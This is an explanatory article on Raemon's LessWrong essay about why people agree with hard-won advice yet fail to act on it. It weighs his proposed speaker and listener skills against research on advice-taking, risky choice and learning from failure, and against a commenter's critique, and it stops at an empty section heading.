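# Raemon's "Subskills of 'Listening to Wisdom'": learning from other people's hard-won lessons

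## Why do people agree with hard-won advice and then not act on it?

*Subskills of “Listening to Wisdom”* is a long essay about why people so rarely learn from other people's mistakes, and the skills speakers and listeners would each need for that to change. Raemon (Ray Arnold) published it on 9 December 2024 on LessWrong, a web forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in the late 2000s, and Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, counts it among the most influential places online for philosophy in the 2010s. Raemon is on the team that runs LessWrong, has organised for the community since 2011, and teaches workshops on solving confusing problems.

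The essay grew out of a conversation about four years earlier, when Raemon overheard yet another startup founder brush off a warning. He later read the post-mortem, and had wondered ever since how to avoid doing the same. A smaller prompt, perhaps the earliest, was a warning he received himself after leaving the house unlocked a few times. A roommate told him that crime actually exists and that burglars had broken into houses in the neighbourhood, and a friend added that a break-in would upset him beyond the loss of his belongings. He thought this was reasonable but hardly changed his mind about crime, and now thinks he probably should have.

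### Three warnings

Raemon opens with three cases, each a sketch of a type.

A graduate student is excited about their work, and someone older warns them that they'll burn out if they don't pace themselves. The student takes this to mean that overwork will leave them "kinda tired and unproductive for like a week". They think the work is worth that, so they overwork and burn out.

A founder announces a plan to solve problem X. The adviser replies that many talented people have tried X, that it turned out messy and intractable, and that the founder needs a different angle or a specific story about why this attempt will go better. The founder takes this to mean that the earlier people didn't try very hard. The adviser then gives specific reasons, Y, why X is difficult. The founder takes this to mean that the team should set aside some time to think about Y but keep basically the same plan, and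 also suspects that the adviser doesn't understand X or Y. A year later, the founder writes a blog post saying that X was hard.

The third listener is a student at a workshop, working on puzzles from *Thinking Physics* that are meant to be solved by reasoning from first principles. The student says the puzzles are impossible without knowing more physics. The instructor explains that the original physicists didn't know that physics either, and that smart non-physicists often get the answers in a few hours. The student takes this as a demand to do something exhausting that won't work, gets the answer wrong after an hour, and puts the remaining effort into explaining why failure was unavoidable. Raemon concedes that the instructor probably explained the method badly.

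I think most readers will find the founder's case the most instructive of the three, because the adviser does what one would normally recommend and gives reasons.

### Soulful knowledge

Part of the problem is tacit knowledge, Michael Polanyi's term for what a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Expertise is full of small details of this sort, which apprentices usually pick up by watching a mentor. Raemon thinks much of what people call wisdom is ordinary tacit knowledge like this, and that video has made some of it much easier to share.

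He calls the rest tacit soulful knowledge. To acquire it, a person has to revise a psychologically load-bearing belief (one that supports their self-image, motivation or way of coping), make a very large revision to a deep belief, or both. The second kind of revision is large either because many other beliefs depend on that belief or because the belief itself has to change enormously.

Revising a load-bearing belief is frightening, since the person may have nothing to put in its place. Raemon's worked example is the physics student. Many people believe that a good person tries hard when a task is difficult and is excused when it is impossible. By that standard, the student is excused if the puzzle is impossible, but if it is merely very hard, the student is obliged to attempt it and is a worse person for not doing so. Evidence that the puzzle is solvable is therefore threatening to a student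 who holds this belief.

Making a very large change to one's beliefs is exhausting, even when nothing about it is frightening. The person has to follow the change through one connected belief after another, and at each stage is tempted to stop and say they've understood. Big beliefs also tend to be ones the person depends on, so revising them is often frightening as well as exhausting.

### How big a change?

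Raemon argues that listeners accept the advice but underestimate how large a change it calls for. In his examples, the graduate student and the founder agree that burnout is real or that projects are hard, make a small adjustment, and don't notice that the speaker meant a change of priorities. This explains why repeating the advice tends to fail, since the listener already agrees with it. The physics student is a different case, because that student doesn't believe the instructor.

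If the error is one of size, a general skill of "appreciating magnitude" might partly replace the evocative story and emotional effort that are otherwise needed. Raemon wonders whether listening to wisdom might sometimes just mean doing the arithmetic and letting the result change one's priorities. Nate Soares had earlier tried meditating on a hundred objects, hoping that a feeling for large numbers would carry over to other things. Andrew Critch, who taught at the Center for Applied Rationality, had suggested picturing a cube ten units on a side, which shows 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in a single view. He also asks people how many minutes a day they lose to some annoyance, and for how many days. He reports that most people, including numerate ones, fail to connect numbers to their lives. Raemon describes himself as only partway to learning the skill.

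In an invented example, the graduate student works ten extra hours a week for a year, which adds 520 hours. Burning out and being unable to work for six months would lose about 1,040 hours, at 40 hours a week. The overwork looks worthwhile if the student expects burnout to mean a tired week, but if it means losing six months, the overwork isn't worthwhile even on hours alone when the chance of burning out is above one half. Appreciating how bad burnout can be therefore matters a lot, but the student also needs to know how likely it is, and the advice to "pace yourself" doesn't include that.

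Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, had described a related problem two years earlier, which he called "sazen". A sazen is a phrase that accurately sums up an idea for people who already have it but can't convey the idea to people who don't. One of his examples is the instruction for a backflip: jump as high as you can, throw your hands at the sky, bring your knees up to your hands. The description is correct, and Sabien repeats it to himself before a flip, but a beginner could do everything it says and still land on their neck. He thinks wisdom nearly always comes in this form. Because the sentence also makes sense to the beginner, both people can wrongly believe that the beginner has understood the idea.

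This fits the graduate student well. To the adviser, "burn out" means a particular year of their life, while the student takes it to mean a tired week, the closest experience they have. Sabien and Raemon disagree about what to do next. Sabien thinks neither person has done anything wrong, and that the listener can reasonably remember the saying until they have the experience that makes sense of it. He compares it to a vaccine that usually doesn't prevent the first illness but helps a person recognise the next one. Raemon wants to prevent the first illness, and he also needs to explain why the founder doesn't change course even after the adviser has unpacked the phrase, which sazen doesn't explain. Enough explanation will close a gap in meaning (Sabien says he doesn't believe in the ineffable), but a belief that supports someone's self-image may survive any amount of it.

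### Advice in the laboratory

The three cases are illustrations and provide only weak evidence. The adviser tells each story, including what the listener supposedly heard. Advisers are also more likely to remember people who ignored them and failed, and a founder who ignored the same warning and succeeded has no reason to write a post-mortem.

Psychologists have measured something close to nodding at advice without acting on it. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it. People favoured their own opinions over the advisers'. They also formed views of an adviser quickly and revised them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. That could make it harder for someone whose first explanation of Y went poorly to persuade the same listener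 later.

The follow-up by Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, shows how the measurement works. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again beside their own answer and an estimate from another student, and gave a final answer, with a small cash bonus for accuracy. If $i$ is the initial estimate, $a$ the advice and $f$ the final answer, the weight of advice is

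$$w = \frac{f - i}{a - i},$$

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. The mean was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below one half. In the sample question, a student puts the opening of the Suez Canal in 1905 and the adviser says 1830; a weight of 0.27 moves the answer to about 1885. The advisers were, on average, slightly more accurate than the students who discounted them.

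The result has held up for numerical estimates. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer et al., 2023) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and concluded that people typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's number. The evidence is weaker for choices between options, and in some of those experiments people followed advice readily, or even too much. People give more weight to experts and to advice on hard tasks, and less when they feel confident or powerful. They also stay closer to the adviser's figure if they haven't already produced their own. The founder arrives confident and with a plan, and this evidence suggests that both make people give advice less weight.

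Yaniv's second study, with 48 people, bears more directly on magnitude because he varied how far the advice lay from the person's own estimate. Among the better-informed half, the weight given to advice fell from 0.33 when it was near to 0.27 at an intermediate distance and 0.17 when it was far. The gaps averaged about 24, 50 and 94 years, so by a rough calculation these people moved 8, 14 and 16 years toward the advice and remained 16, 37 and 78 years away from it. That looks a lot like Raemon's listener, who has moved further than for a minor correction but is still far short of the advice. The less-informed half, however, showed no clear decline, and Kämmer and colleagues list several later experiments in which advice at an intermediate distance had the most influence.

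Yaniv's results are a problem for this diagnosis. The students could see on the screen exactly how large a change the adviser's number called for, and they discounted it anyway, so a listener can fall short without misjudging the size of the change. They also had no self-image to protect on a question about the Suez Canal, and they answered privately, with no need to justify themselves. Yaniv prefers the plainer explanation that people have access to their own reasons but not the adviser's, and so give their own view more weight.

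If that is what happens to the founder, the remedy is to show more of the adviser's reasoning, and grieving for a lost belief may be irrelevant. The two accounts overlap, because tacit knowledge is by definition a set of reasons that the adviser can't fully show. They differ over listeners who understand the reasons and still don't act on the advice. Raemon's account predicts many such people, but the date-guessing experiments can't test this because they gave participants no reasons.

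Discounting advice may also be more sensible than it looks. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter on the same kind of experiment, suggests that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can go very badly. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) describes people who trust an adviser as more likely to follow the advice without examining it closely, which can help or hurt them. In Yaniv's first study, giving advice partial weight reduced the average error in guessing dates from 56 years to 45, and giving it the best average weight would have reduced the error only slightly more. Averaging two guesses about a date cancels some of the error in each, but a founder who goes a third of the way towards abandoning a plan gets no such benefit and may just have a worse version of the plan.

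### Odds on paper and odds in life

Both Raemon and Sabien assume that living through something teaches its weight better than hearing about it, but research on risky choice complicates this. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read a description of the possible outcomes and their odds with people who learned them by sampling, and found that the two groups could choose very differently. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that people overweight rare events when they read about them, but behave as if they underweight them when they learn from experience.

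A certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 have the same average loss. People who choose between them repeatedly, and see the result each time, prefer the certain loss at first but switch to the gamble within about five rounds.

Part of the reason may be sampling error. Ten draws from that gamble, with its 5% chance of loss, contain no losses about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), so most people who try it ten times see only evidence that it is safe. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error accounts for the discrepancy. Barron and Ursino hold that some underweighting remains after accounting for it. The dispute matters less for advice, because a novice's sample is small either way.

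This can explain the graduate student's inaction without any failure of imagination. The student has worked flat out for several years, through exams and deadlines, without burning out, and weighs that real evidence against one person's warning. The student is generalising correctly from unrepresentative experience, and the adviser may be too, since anyone who met the 1-in-20 loss within ten draws saw it at least twice as often as its true rate.

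The comparison is imperfect because a warning about burnout comes without odds, so it isn't quite what the experimenters call a description, and because burnout can change a person in ways that losing 20 points does not. Still, the comparison leads to a different prediction from Raemon's. His student never takes the warning in and keeps working at the same pace. If uneventful experience is the cause, the student should slow down for a few weeks, notice that nothing bad has happened, and gradually return to the old pace. That student understood the advice from the start and would benefit more from a reminder a few months later than from a more moving story.

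## What skills does the essay say the speaker and the listener need?

Telling a more moving story is still a large part of what Raemon recommends, but he asks more of the listener than most advice on storytelling does. People have always taught one another through stories, and he doesn't claim otherwise. *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"* divides the process into about fifteen skills and proposes that story-listening, or imagining another person's experience closely enough to learn from it, is a skill people can practise.

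Raemon sorts the skills into four clusters: telling a story accurately and with impact, listening to one in the same way, judging what is healthy for oneself, and judging what is healthy for someone else. Accuracy matters as much as impact because a false story can also be moving.

### Seven skills for the Giver, eight for the Receiver

The Giver, who has the lesson, needs:

- Introspection: knowing exactly what the lesson consists of, and how someone could wrongly believe they have it.
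- Clear reasoning about their own thinking: picking out the moments when having the lesson changed what they did.
- Modelling other people: checking whether the Receiver has caught the fine distinctions, and finding an approach that suits them.
- Teaching: explaining a subtle idea clearly.
- Conveying importance: showing, by tone of voice and eye contact as well as words, that the lesson is worth hearing.
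- Storytelling: describing what happened, how it felt, and why it weighs more than the bare words suggest.
- Emotional safety (conditionally optional): watching for ways the Receiver might get hurt.

The Receiver, who is trying to absorb it, needs:

- Caring: sincerely believing that an important belief of theirs has to change.
- Persistence: carrying on past several points at which they want to say they've got it.
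- Self-knowledge: understanding how their own mind works and which beliefs it leans on.
- Knowing when they aren't ready: trying out an idea without yet adopting it (sandboxing).
- Grieving: letting go of beliefs that matter to them, sometimes partly in advance (pre-grieving).
- Emotional regulation: building enough lasting stability to cope with losing such a belief, which takes more than calming down for the moment.
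- Interviewing (conditionally optional): drawing out what the Giver knows but can't readily explain.
- Imagination: simulating an experience they haven't had, or building it from similar ones they have.

Raemon thinks that, for all the skills on the list, high skill in one person can probably make up for low skill in the other, as long as each has some minimum. The optional skills show this most clearly. A Receiver who can handle delicate emotional work alone doesn't strictly need the Giver to watch over them, though Raemon recommends that both keep watch. If the Giver explains well, the Receiver doesn't need to interview them. A Receiver who interviews well can also piece the story together and then ask the Giver whether it's right. Raemon is fairly confident that a pair needs all of these abilities somehow, but expects people to supply them in different ways. He thinks in stories, for example,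 and knows people who think in mathematics and seem to get the same work done.

However, Receivers seem better able to make up for a Giver's lack of skill than Givers are to make up for a Receiver's. A patient Receiver can learn a lesson from a very poor storyteller, but Receivers have to do their own grieving, however skilled the Giver is.

Raemon described that skill earlier, in *Deliberate Grieving*. By grieving he means coming to terms with the fact that something important is gone, can't exist now, or never existed. He first works out what he has lost and what the world looks like without it, which can take hours or months. The release that follows is usually much faster. During the pandemic he fell out with members of his quarantine bubble. After several weeks of brooding, he worked out that he wanted respected elders of the community to interview everyone and decide who was at fault.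 Talking it over with a friend, he saw that this wasn't going to happen, and he cried and felt lighter. He gets most of his practice on smaller losses, such as a website design that his colleagues didn't want. He prefers "grieving" to "letting go" because it implies that the thing was worth having.

Raemon wrote in a later comment that the post's tone had somewhat oversold his approach, and that major losses still take a long time to grieve. This is a problem for a skill that people are supposed to use in conversation. A Receiver may manage within an hour to give up their belief that they already understand the lesson, which Raemon also counts as grieving, but giving up the belief the lesson addresses could take months.

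### From a saying to a scene

The skills follow a rough sequence. The Giver starts with particular decisions and looks for moments when someone with the lesson would have acted differently from someone with only a pale version of it. The Receiver then asks about the pale version. In Raemon's example, the Receiver summarises the lesson as they understand it and asks what a person who said "I got this" and gave that summary would probably still be missing. The Receiver tries to imagine living through the experience only after asking this.

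Suppose the adviser who tells the graduate student "pace yourself" once burned out over a thesis chapter. The saying comes from an evening in March when the adviser, after a month of bad sleep, noticed that reading a page now took three attempts and decided to push on until the deadline. The student sums up the lesson as taking Sundays off, and the adviser replies that they took Sundays off too, until the first deadline that mattered. The student now has something definite to imagine and knows a warning sign that the saying left out, which is needing three attempts to read a page.

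The question about pale versions is especially useful, and it's also the easiest part to borrow. Raemon thinks listeners typically agree with a lesson but make too small a change, and the question catches this error before anyone has to feel anything. It can't help if the Giver doesn't know the answer.

### "Impossible problems can be solved"

Raemon's fullest example is the lesson that his physics student resists. Raemon worked on it for about twenty minutes while preparing to try the method with George Wang, a participant in one of his workshops. He immediately acknowledges that the lesson is literally false, because some problems really are impossible. But a frustrated student has no attention left to distinguish problems that feel impossible from those that are, and needs to know that the feeling can be wrong.

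Raemon first describes how someone who has learned the lesson would behave. They spend little effort on calling the problem impossible or rehearsing excuses, and when they notice themselves thinking it's impossible, they may rephrase the thought as "I don't currently see how to do this". They reliably find something to try, for instance by listing the reasons the problem is hard and looking for a way around each, and what they try sometimes works. Feeling that a problem is impossible doesn't demoralise them or slow their thinking.

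A stubborn person might do all of that, so Raemon adds that a wise one also knows when to stop. They judge their limits well, take breaks, and give up on some problems. If a clever, direct approach hasn't worked, they don't keep going just to look determined. Raemon admits that he is confused about how to avoid both stopping too early and persisting too long. He senses a difference between "I should leave this and maybe come back later" and "this is stupid and I should give up", but can't yet describe it well. This is a serious gap because it concerns the point where persistence becomes a mistake, and he lists understanding exactly what the lesson consists of among the skills a Giver should have.

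Next he imagines telling the student and asks what would go wrong. At first the student won't engage. Raemon would tell them privately, either gently or like a tough coach, that there seems to be something they aren't trying to hear. He thinks this might work if they already trust him. A less obvious failure is that the student takes the message in as a scolding inner voice that constantly demands the impossible, without the mental habits that make trying worthwhile. To prevent that, Raemon would also teach them to notice when they are grinding pointlessly. His provisional rule is to think of at least ten approaches, including two they have never tried, and to take a break of days or weeks if the work still feels pointless half an hour later.

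The student also needs a tool. At one workshop, a participant said they couldn't have solved a problem because they didn't know a certain physics concept. Raemon told them that he had got stuck on the same concept and had spent an hour exploring two or three ways to invent it himself. He had then got the question wrong for an unrelated reason. The participant seemed to find the story helpful anyway, perhaps because it showed a way to handle not knowing something and didn't depend on Raemon being brilliant.

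Self-image is harder to change, because calling the puzzle impossible excuses the student from trying. Raemon once put off some paperwork for two days, though it only required skimming notes and ticking six boxes. On the third day, he told himself that his thinking techniques would probably produce a plan, and he felt furious because he would then have to do the paperwork. The reluctance also reflects how tiring hard thinking is. When he spent two weeks trying to get every *Thinking Physics* puzzle right, four hours of thinking a day left him wrecked each evening.

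Raemon answers that a person can recognise a task as possible and worthwhile and still not do it. The student's morality requires them to do whatever is possible and worth doing, but they can't bear to look at anything they couldn't cope with, so their picture of the world becomes distorted. By its own standards, a morality that has this effect should change. Someone who sees the task clearly and declines it is still a good person, and a better one than someone who pretends it can't be done. Raemon thinks this argument would have persuaded his younger self but might not persuade others. He also concedes that truly believing it might take a separate transfer of wisdom, repeating the same steps. If that happens often, the method could take far longer than a conversation.

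All of this only prepares the student to consider the lesson. Someone who learned it the ordinary way would have met a problem that seemed so hopeless they avoided thinking about it, asked what would happen if they tackled it anyway, and found a plan that worked. They would then know that feeling hopeless wasn't a reliable sign that a problem was impossible. So in the last step, the student imagines going through the same experience in order, first seeing the problem as impossible, then being unable to shake off that feeling, and finally overcoming it.

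Raemon cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making History Available* as a forerunner, which proposed a similar exercise for history. Yudkowsky had once come up with an explanation that explained nothing, and later saw that he had repeated the mistake of the vitalists, who explained living things by a special life force. Reading about the vitalists hadn't helped him avoid their mistake. He thought living through past scientific revolutions would have helped, so he resolved to think as if everything in the history books had happened to him.

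Yudkowsky's own cautions count against Raemon's version, though. He corrects for the bias of history books by remembering "a thousand peasants for every ruler". Raemon's student imagines solving a single problem, and by the same principle should also imagine many afternoons of failing to solve it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky mocks the argument that you would find a pot of gold if you went to the end of the rainbow, "which just proves my point". A student who imagines solving a seemingly impossible problem similarly learns nothing about how often such problems can be solved, because the student made up the outcome. The evidence has to come from something that really happened to the Giver, and imagination can only help the student give it proper weight.

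### Learning from fiction

Raemon is hopeful about this partly because people already learn this way from novels. People who live under a dictatorship find out how bad it is, but by then they may be unable to get rid of it. Readers of George Orwell's *1984* learn some of the same lesson without having to live through it. Their understanding is probably shallower, but it can be clearer in places, since Orwell could explain what a citizen surrounded by propaganda might never work out. A novel also reaches many people at once, unlike a mentor with an apprentice.

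This is decent evidence that a story can make a danger feel large. It is weaker evidence that a story can teach a lesson that requires listeners to give up a belief they depend on, because few people start *1984* with a self-image that depends on dictatorship being tolerable. Raemon also doesn't show that readers act differently afterwards, and the original complaint about the graduate student was a failure to act.

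Raemon admits that people can learn the wrong thing from stories. He first learned about defeating impossibility from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. Raemon didn't care much about defeating death, but it had never occurred to him that people were allowed to set their ambitions that high. He also came away vaguely believing that rationality would give people superpowers, perhaps not overnight but surely with visible progress after seven years. The story includes a warning that some projects might take thirty years or a hundred, which he remembers, but it evidently made less of an impression on him than the adventure did.

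Later he read Rosemary Kirstein's Steerswoman novels, about travelling scholars, and took almost the opposite lesson from them, that rationality mostly just helps a little in finding the right answer when things are confusing. He says they showed him what it's like to realise that a powerful story has oversold its promise. His rough impression is that a simple trick sometimes returns 300% on the effort, but that someone who keeps working at it gets more like 10 to 20% a year once the time spent looking for tricks is included. If he had to keep only one of the two lessons, he would still keep the first. After some fourteen years he thinks his life is in better order and several skills are coming together, though he says he hasn't yet done anything demonstrably impressive with them.

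He couldn't have judged from the force of either story which was closer to the truth. Yudkowsky explains part of the reason in his essay on fictional evidence. A novelist has to choose one course of events and fill in the details, and can't write "I don't know" or give the odds. People who cite the *Terminator* films don't believe they have seen the future, but they reason as though the events had happened on another planet. Fiction can therefore make readers feel how big an outcome would be without giving them any idea how likely it is, and the warning about burnout had the same defect.

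Raemon acknowledges the danger. He thinks God isn't real, but points out that a reader can get a deep sense of God's glory from the Bible. He offers no general test for telling a true story from a false one. Unlike a reader, though, a Receiver can ask the Giver how often things turned out differently.

### When to listen harder

Listening this closely takes a lot of effort, and nobody can do it all the time. Raemon suggests it may be worth it when the listener notices that either person keeps repeating the same points in a slightly agitated way. The person repeating themselves may have failed to get something across, but they may also be upset about something else, or may not have noticed that the other person understood long ago and wants to raise a different point. A couple of seconds' thought is sometimes enough to tell. Otherwise, he suggests mentioning the repetition and asking what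 hasn't got through. He had tried this two or three times when he wrote the essay, and it seemed to work.

He also recommends paraphrasing whenever either person thinks the other is missing something. This checks whether they understand each other and slows the conversation enough that they stop talking over one another. Insisting harder tends to backfire because people mirror each other, and he finds that someone who feels heard often becomes readier to listen. His main obstacle to listening is that he already thinks of himself as a good listener. When he notices himself resisting more effort, or deciding that he has listened enough, he tries to grieve a little for that self-image.

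Raemon quotes Ben Kuhn on paraphrasing. Kuhn argues in *To Listen Well, Get Curious* that the usual advice to repeat people's words back to them copies only the outward behavior of good listeners. Good listeners do often repeat things, but because they are curious and want a precise picture of what the other person is thinking. In one of Kuhn's examples, an anarchist colleague called his plan for a default meeting time authoritarian. Kuhn was tempted to attribute the objection to politics, but he kept asking questions and eventually found that the colleague had missed the word "default" and thought the time would be compulsory.

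Raemon agrees about curiosity, and thinks Givers need it as much as Receivers do, but he still considers deliberate paraphrasing useful. Kuhn puts more of the blame on the person giving the advice. When people seem to want to be heard, not helped, he suspects the help was bad because the helper hadn't asked enough questions. The founder in Raemon's second case suspects that the adviser doesn't understand the problem, and may be right, since the adviser explains twice why the plan will fail but never asks what the plan is.

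## Does the method work, and what do its critics say?

In the one trial that *Subskills of “Listening to Wisdom”* describes, Raemon was the Receiver. George Wang, the workshop participant, had told him that he was probably missing something deep about deliberate practice. Raemon had practised physics puzzles, a video game and some coding, but never a competitive game, and Wang thought he should get at least moderately good at one. Raemon thought this sounded important but didn't want to do it, because such practice is exhausting and he had limited time for it. He guessed that chess would take him 40 to 120 hours. He proposed spending an hour trying to pass the lesson on by talking, since he could still play chess later if that failed. Wang asked whether he was sure this would be easier, then agreed.

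### Two hours instead of forty

The conversation took two hours. Raemon felt clever at the start because he had just planned how to teach his own lesson about impossible problems. Then he looked at his notes and saw that the plan required him to listen better than he ever had. He also noticed that he had expected the plan to work the first time, although he believed the skills were hard.

His main tool was to keep asking why this was special to competitive practice. He asked what would be missing if he played chess against a computer in a world where nobody played competitively. Whenever one of them was confused, they slowed down and looked for the distinction they had lost.

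One answer was a sense of scale. A chess rating shows how someone compares with everyone else who plays, while a score of 10,000 in a single-player game does not. Raemon cites a figure of 605 million adult chess players, so each percentile is about six million people. After a hundred hours of practice, someone might have passed millions of players and still have hundreds of millions ahead of them. Raemon had spent about 40 hours on *Thinking Physics* and had no idea how good he was.

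Old games are also unusually good for practice. Chess players have worked out over centuries which techniques to learn and in what order, and teachers are available. Raemon mostly invents his own exercises and guesses which will work. He suspects that training in an established game would teach him to spend more time looking for teachers and proven exercises, though Wang didn't say so explicitly.

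They also discussed feedback. A player who loses a game often can't tell which move caused the loss, but a coach can correct a move within seconds, and so can a chess program that plays far better than any human. Wang later added that trust helps as well as speed. Players who completely trust the source don't second-guess it, so they may learn what it feels like to accept a correction fully. Raemon thought this mattered well beyond games, and it fits his diagnosis that people accept advice but change too little.

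Partway through, Raemon got excited about competitive spirit and brought up his own memories, such as a day of go-karting when he could judge his driving only by whether he kept up with a colleague. He then noticed that Wang seemed less engaged, and realised that this was his topic and not Wang's. This happened within two hours, even though he had written himself a reminder to listen.

They never got to what Raemon would do differently if he had fully absorbed the lesson. He guessed afterwards that he would plan more realistically for how long mastery takes, judge better what beginners and experts are likely to know, and hesitate less before fully accepting a correction when that was right. This is a large omission because the essay's method has the Giver start from particular decisions that the lesson changed, so they tested only part of the method in the two hours.

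The interview also didn't cover some of what Wang knew. In the comments on the essay, he added that competitive games had probably taught him to spot which part of a situation will decide the outcome, and that this seemed hard to practise elsewhere. He also offered an analogy more vivid than most of what the two of them had produced together: someone who wins every fight with a sucker punch may conclude that they should practise sucker punches, until they visit a martial arts gym.

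Raemon thinks he achieved a few partial transfers that felt new and valuable, but he doesn't claim a complete one. He says the conversation mostly gave him an outline of the wisdom he lacked. Even that could be a good use of time. The conversation took two hours and the shortest course of chess would have taken forty, so the conversation needed to teach him only about a twentieth as much to be equally worthwhile per hour. It's impossible to say whether it did without playing the chess.

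### PoignardAzur's objections

A LessWrong user called PoignardAzur found the essay's opening cases compelling but thought the rest didn't deliver on them, with too much personal anecdote for the amount of usable advice and no unifying idea about why teaching fails. Raemon replied that the essay was mainly a blueprint, a list of skills that he believed to be complete and wanted readers to correct. He said the anecdotes were the instructions, since people normally gain wisdom through a long string of setbacks and he was trying to give readers a much shorter version of about fourteen years of his own. If so, the essay was itself an attempt to pass on hard-won wisdom, and it didn't work for PoignardAzur.

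PoignardAzur's general attitude was "epistemic learned helplessness", which means refusing to be moved by a persuasive argument, even one you can't refute, because so many persuasive arguments have turned out to be wrong. If a dozen inventors have failed to reach the moon using Aristotle's physics, an onlooker can reasonably expect the next dozen to fail too, even without being able to explain that they need Newton's. Raemon accepted that it was reasonable to treat his theory as bogus until better evidence arrived, especially for someone far from having the prerequisite skills. PoignardAzur answered that Raemon should treat it as bogus too.

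PoignardAzur was also suspicious of there being fifteen skills, supported by a collage of stories. It looked to PoignardAzur as if Raemon wasn't confident in any one part of the theory and had built in redundancy. Raemon defended the list by saying that each skill is worth having anyway, so people who learn them benefit even if the theory is wrong.

A claim that all fifteen subskills are necessary is easier to refute than a claim about one, so I don't think redundancy is quite the right criticism. If Raemon were 95% sure of each skill independently, he should be only about 46% sure of the whole list ($0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$). But he also lets people compensate for missing skills and supply them in different ways, which makes a counterexample hard to recognise. In a separate discussion of skills such as listening, he agreed with a commenter that the benefits often appear only above some threshold,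 so someone who learned ten of the fifteen and noticed no benefit wouldn't have refuted him either.

PoignardAzur was harshest about the trial, objecting that it had failed much more than it succeeded, yet Raemon was about as enthusiastic as before and hadn't gone on to play chess, his fallback. Raemon's guesses about what he would have learned made PoignardAzur angry, who thought that someone who hadn't reached the lesson shouldn't fill it in. Raemon said that his approach was to try the method, see how well it worked, improve it and report honestly. He didn't dispute the point about chess, even when PoignardAzur repeated it.

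The complaint about the guesses seems too strong to me, since Raemon labelled them as guesses. But he could have asked Wang whether they were right, and his own method includes checking the Receiver's version with the Giver.

PoignardAzur argued that Raemon should distrust his own enthusiasm and look for ways to prove himself wrong, because many people have sincerely believed in grand theories of this kind and found examples of them working, but the theories still failed. Raemon agreed that trying to falsify his ideas was important, that he hadn't been doing it, and that it should be at least part of his approach. He also thought it would be difficult, because self-improvement is slow and its effects are subtle. Randomised trials are expensive, and he thought they make sense only once you already know the effect is large. He was mainly testing the ideas by teaching junior programmers to debug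 and to judge code, and he didn't expect this to produce data that should persuade PoignardAzur.

Raemon then defended the weaker claim that you can deliberately find out why someone subtly changed their mind, work out what you would do differently if you agreed, and perhaps imagine the events that persuaded them. He would be extremely surprised if this didn't help at all, but not if it never worked as well as actually burning out or playing 200 hours of chess. PoignardAzur wouldn't be very surprised if it didn't help, and suspected that this sort of wisdom has to enter kinds of memory that talking and imagining never reach.

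Raemon is probably right about the weaker claim, but "help at all" is an easy standard to meet. An ordinary conversation with an experienced friend would meet it without any need for fifteen skills.

### Do people learn by failing?

PoignardAzur argued instead that people learn by trying something and failing, and that a teacher should set up a task, let students fail at it, and then have them compare notes and hold post-mortems, as PoignardAzur's software engineering school did. Raemon agreed that failure is an important part of learning.

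Well-known experiments by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach seemed to show the opposite. They reported in 2019 that people learn less from failure than from success, because failure threatens the ego and they tune out. In one study, participants guessed which of two symbols in an ancient script represented an animal. Whatever they chose, some were told they were right and others that they were wrong. With only two symbols, either reply revealed the answer. After guessing on three pairs, participants saw each pair again and had to pick the symbol for a non-living object, which was always the one that didn't represent the animal. Scores were about 20 percentage points higher after success than after failure, and other researchers replicated the effect with the same task. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach also reported that people learned as much from other people's failures as from their successes, which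 would be encouraging for Raemon.

However, Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, showed that the scoring can produce this gap by itself. Someone who first guesses that the left-hand symbol is the animal, and learns nothing from the feedback, will pick the right-hand symbol as the object. The answer key counts this as correct if the experimenters had called the first guess right, and as wrong if they had called it wrong.

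Let $\lambda$ be the average chance of learning from feedback, $\delta$ the extra chance of learning when the feedback is success, and $\rho$ the chance that someone who hasn't learned answers consistently. The gap between the two groups is then

$$(2\rho - 1)(1 - \lambda) + \delta.$$

If people learn half the time from either kind of feedback ($\lambda = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$) and are consistent 70% of the time when they haven't learned, they will score 85% after success and 65% after failure. This reproduces the 20-point gap with no difference in learning.

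Spiller then ran the task without giving any feedback, and sorted the 395 participants into "success" and "failure" groups only afterwards. Their answers were consistent 88% of the time. The "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%, although nobody could have learned anything. Replications that used the same task have the same problem. Spiller has shown that this task can't settle whether people learn equally well from failure, not that they do. The finding about other people's failures may have a similar explanation, since a person who watches someone else guess has no earlier answer of their own to stay consistent with.

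Even a sound version of the task would tell us little about burnout or startups. The task offers only two symbols, so a wrong choice reveals the right one, but a founder whose company fails may not know which decision was to blame. Raemon's founder fails and, a year later, writes only that X was hard. PoignardAzur's school partly avoided this problem by having students try again and compare notes, but people can't easily repeat a burnout to learn from it.

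Research on real projects is more relevant. *When Error Learning Orientation Leads to Learning From Project Failure* reports that employees who generally see errors as useful learned more when a project failed, and that "positive grieving" statistically accounted for the connection. The attitude was less strongly linked to grieving among people who were more afraid of losing face. This fits Raemon's view that people have to come to terms with a loss before they can learn from it, and it suggests that failing isn't enough to make people learn. But the study concerns people's own failures rather than other people's, and the statistical link doesn't establish that grieving caused the learning.

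### Feelings that words can't pass on

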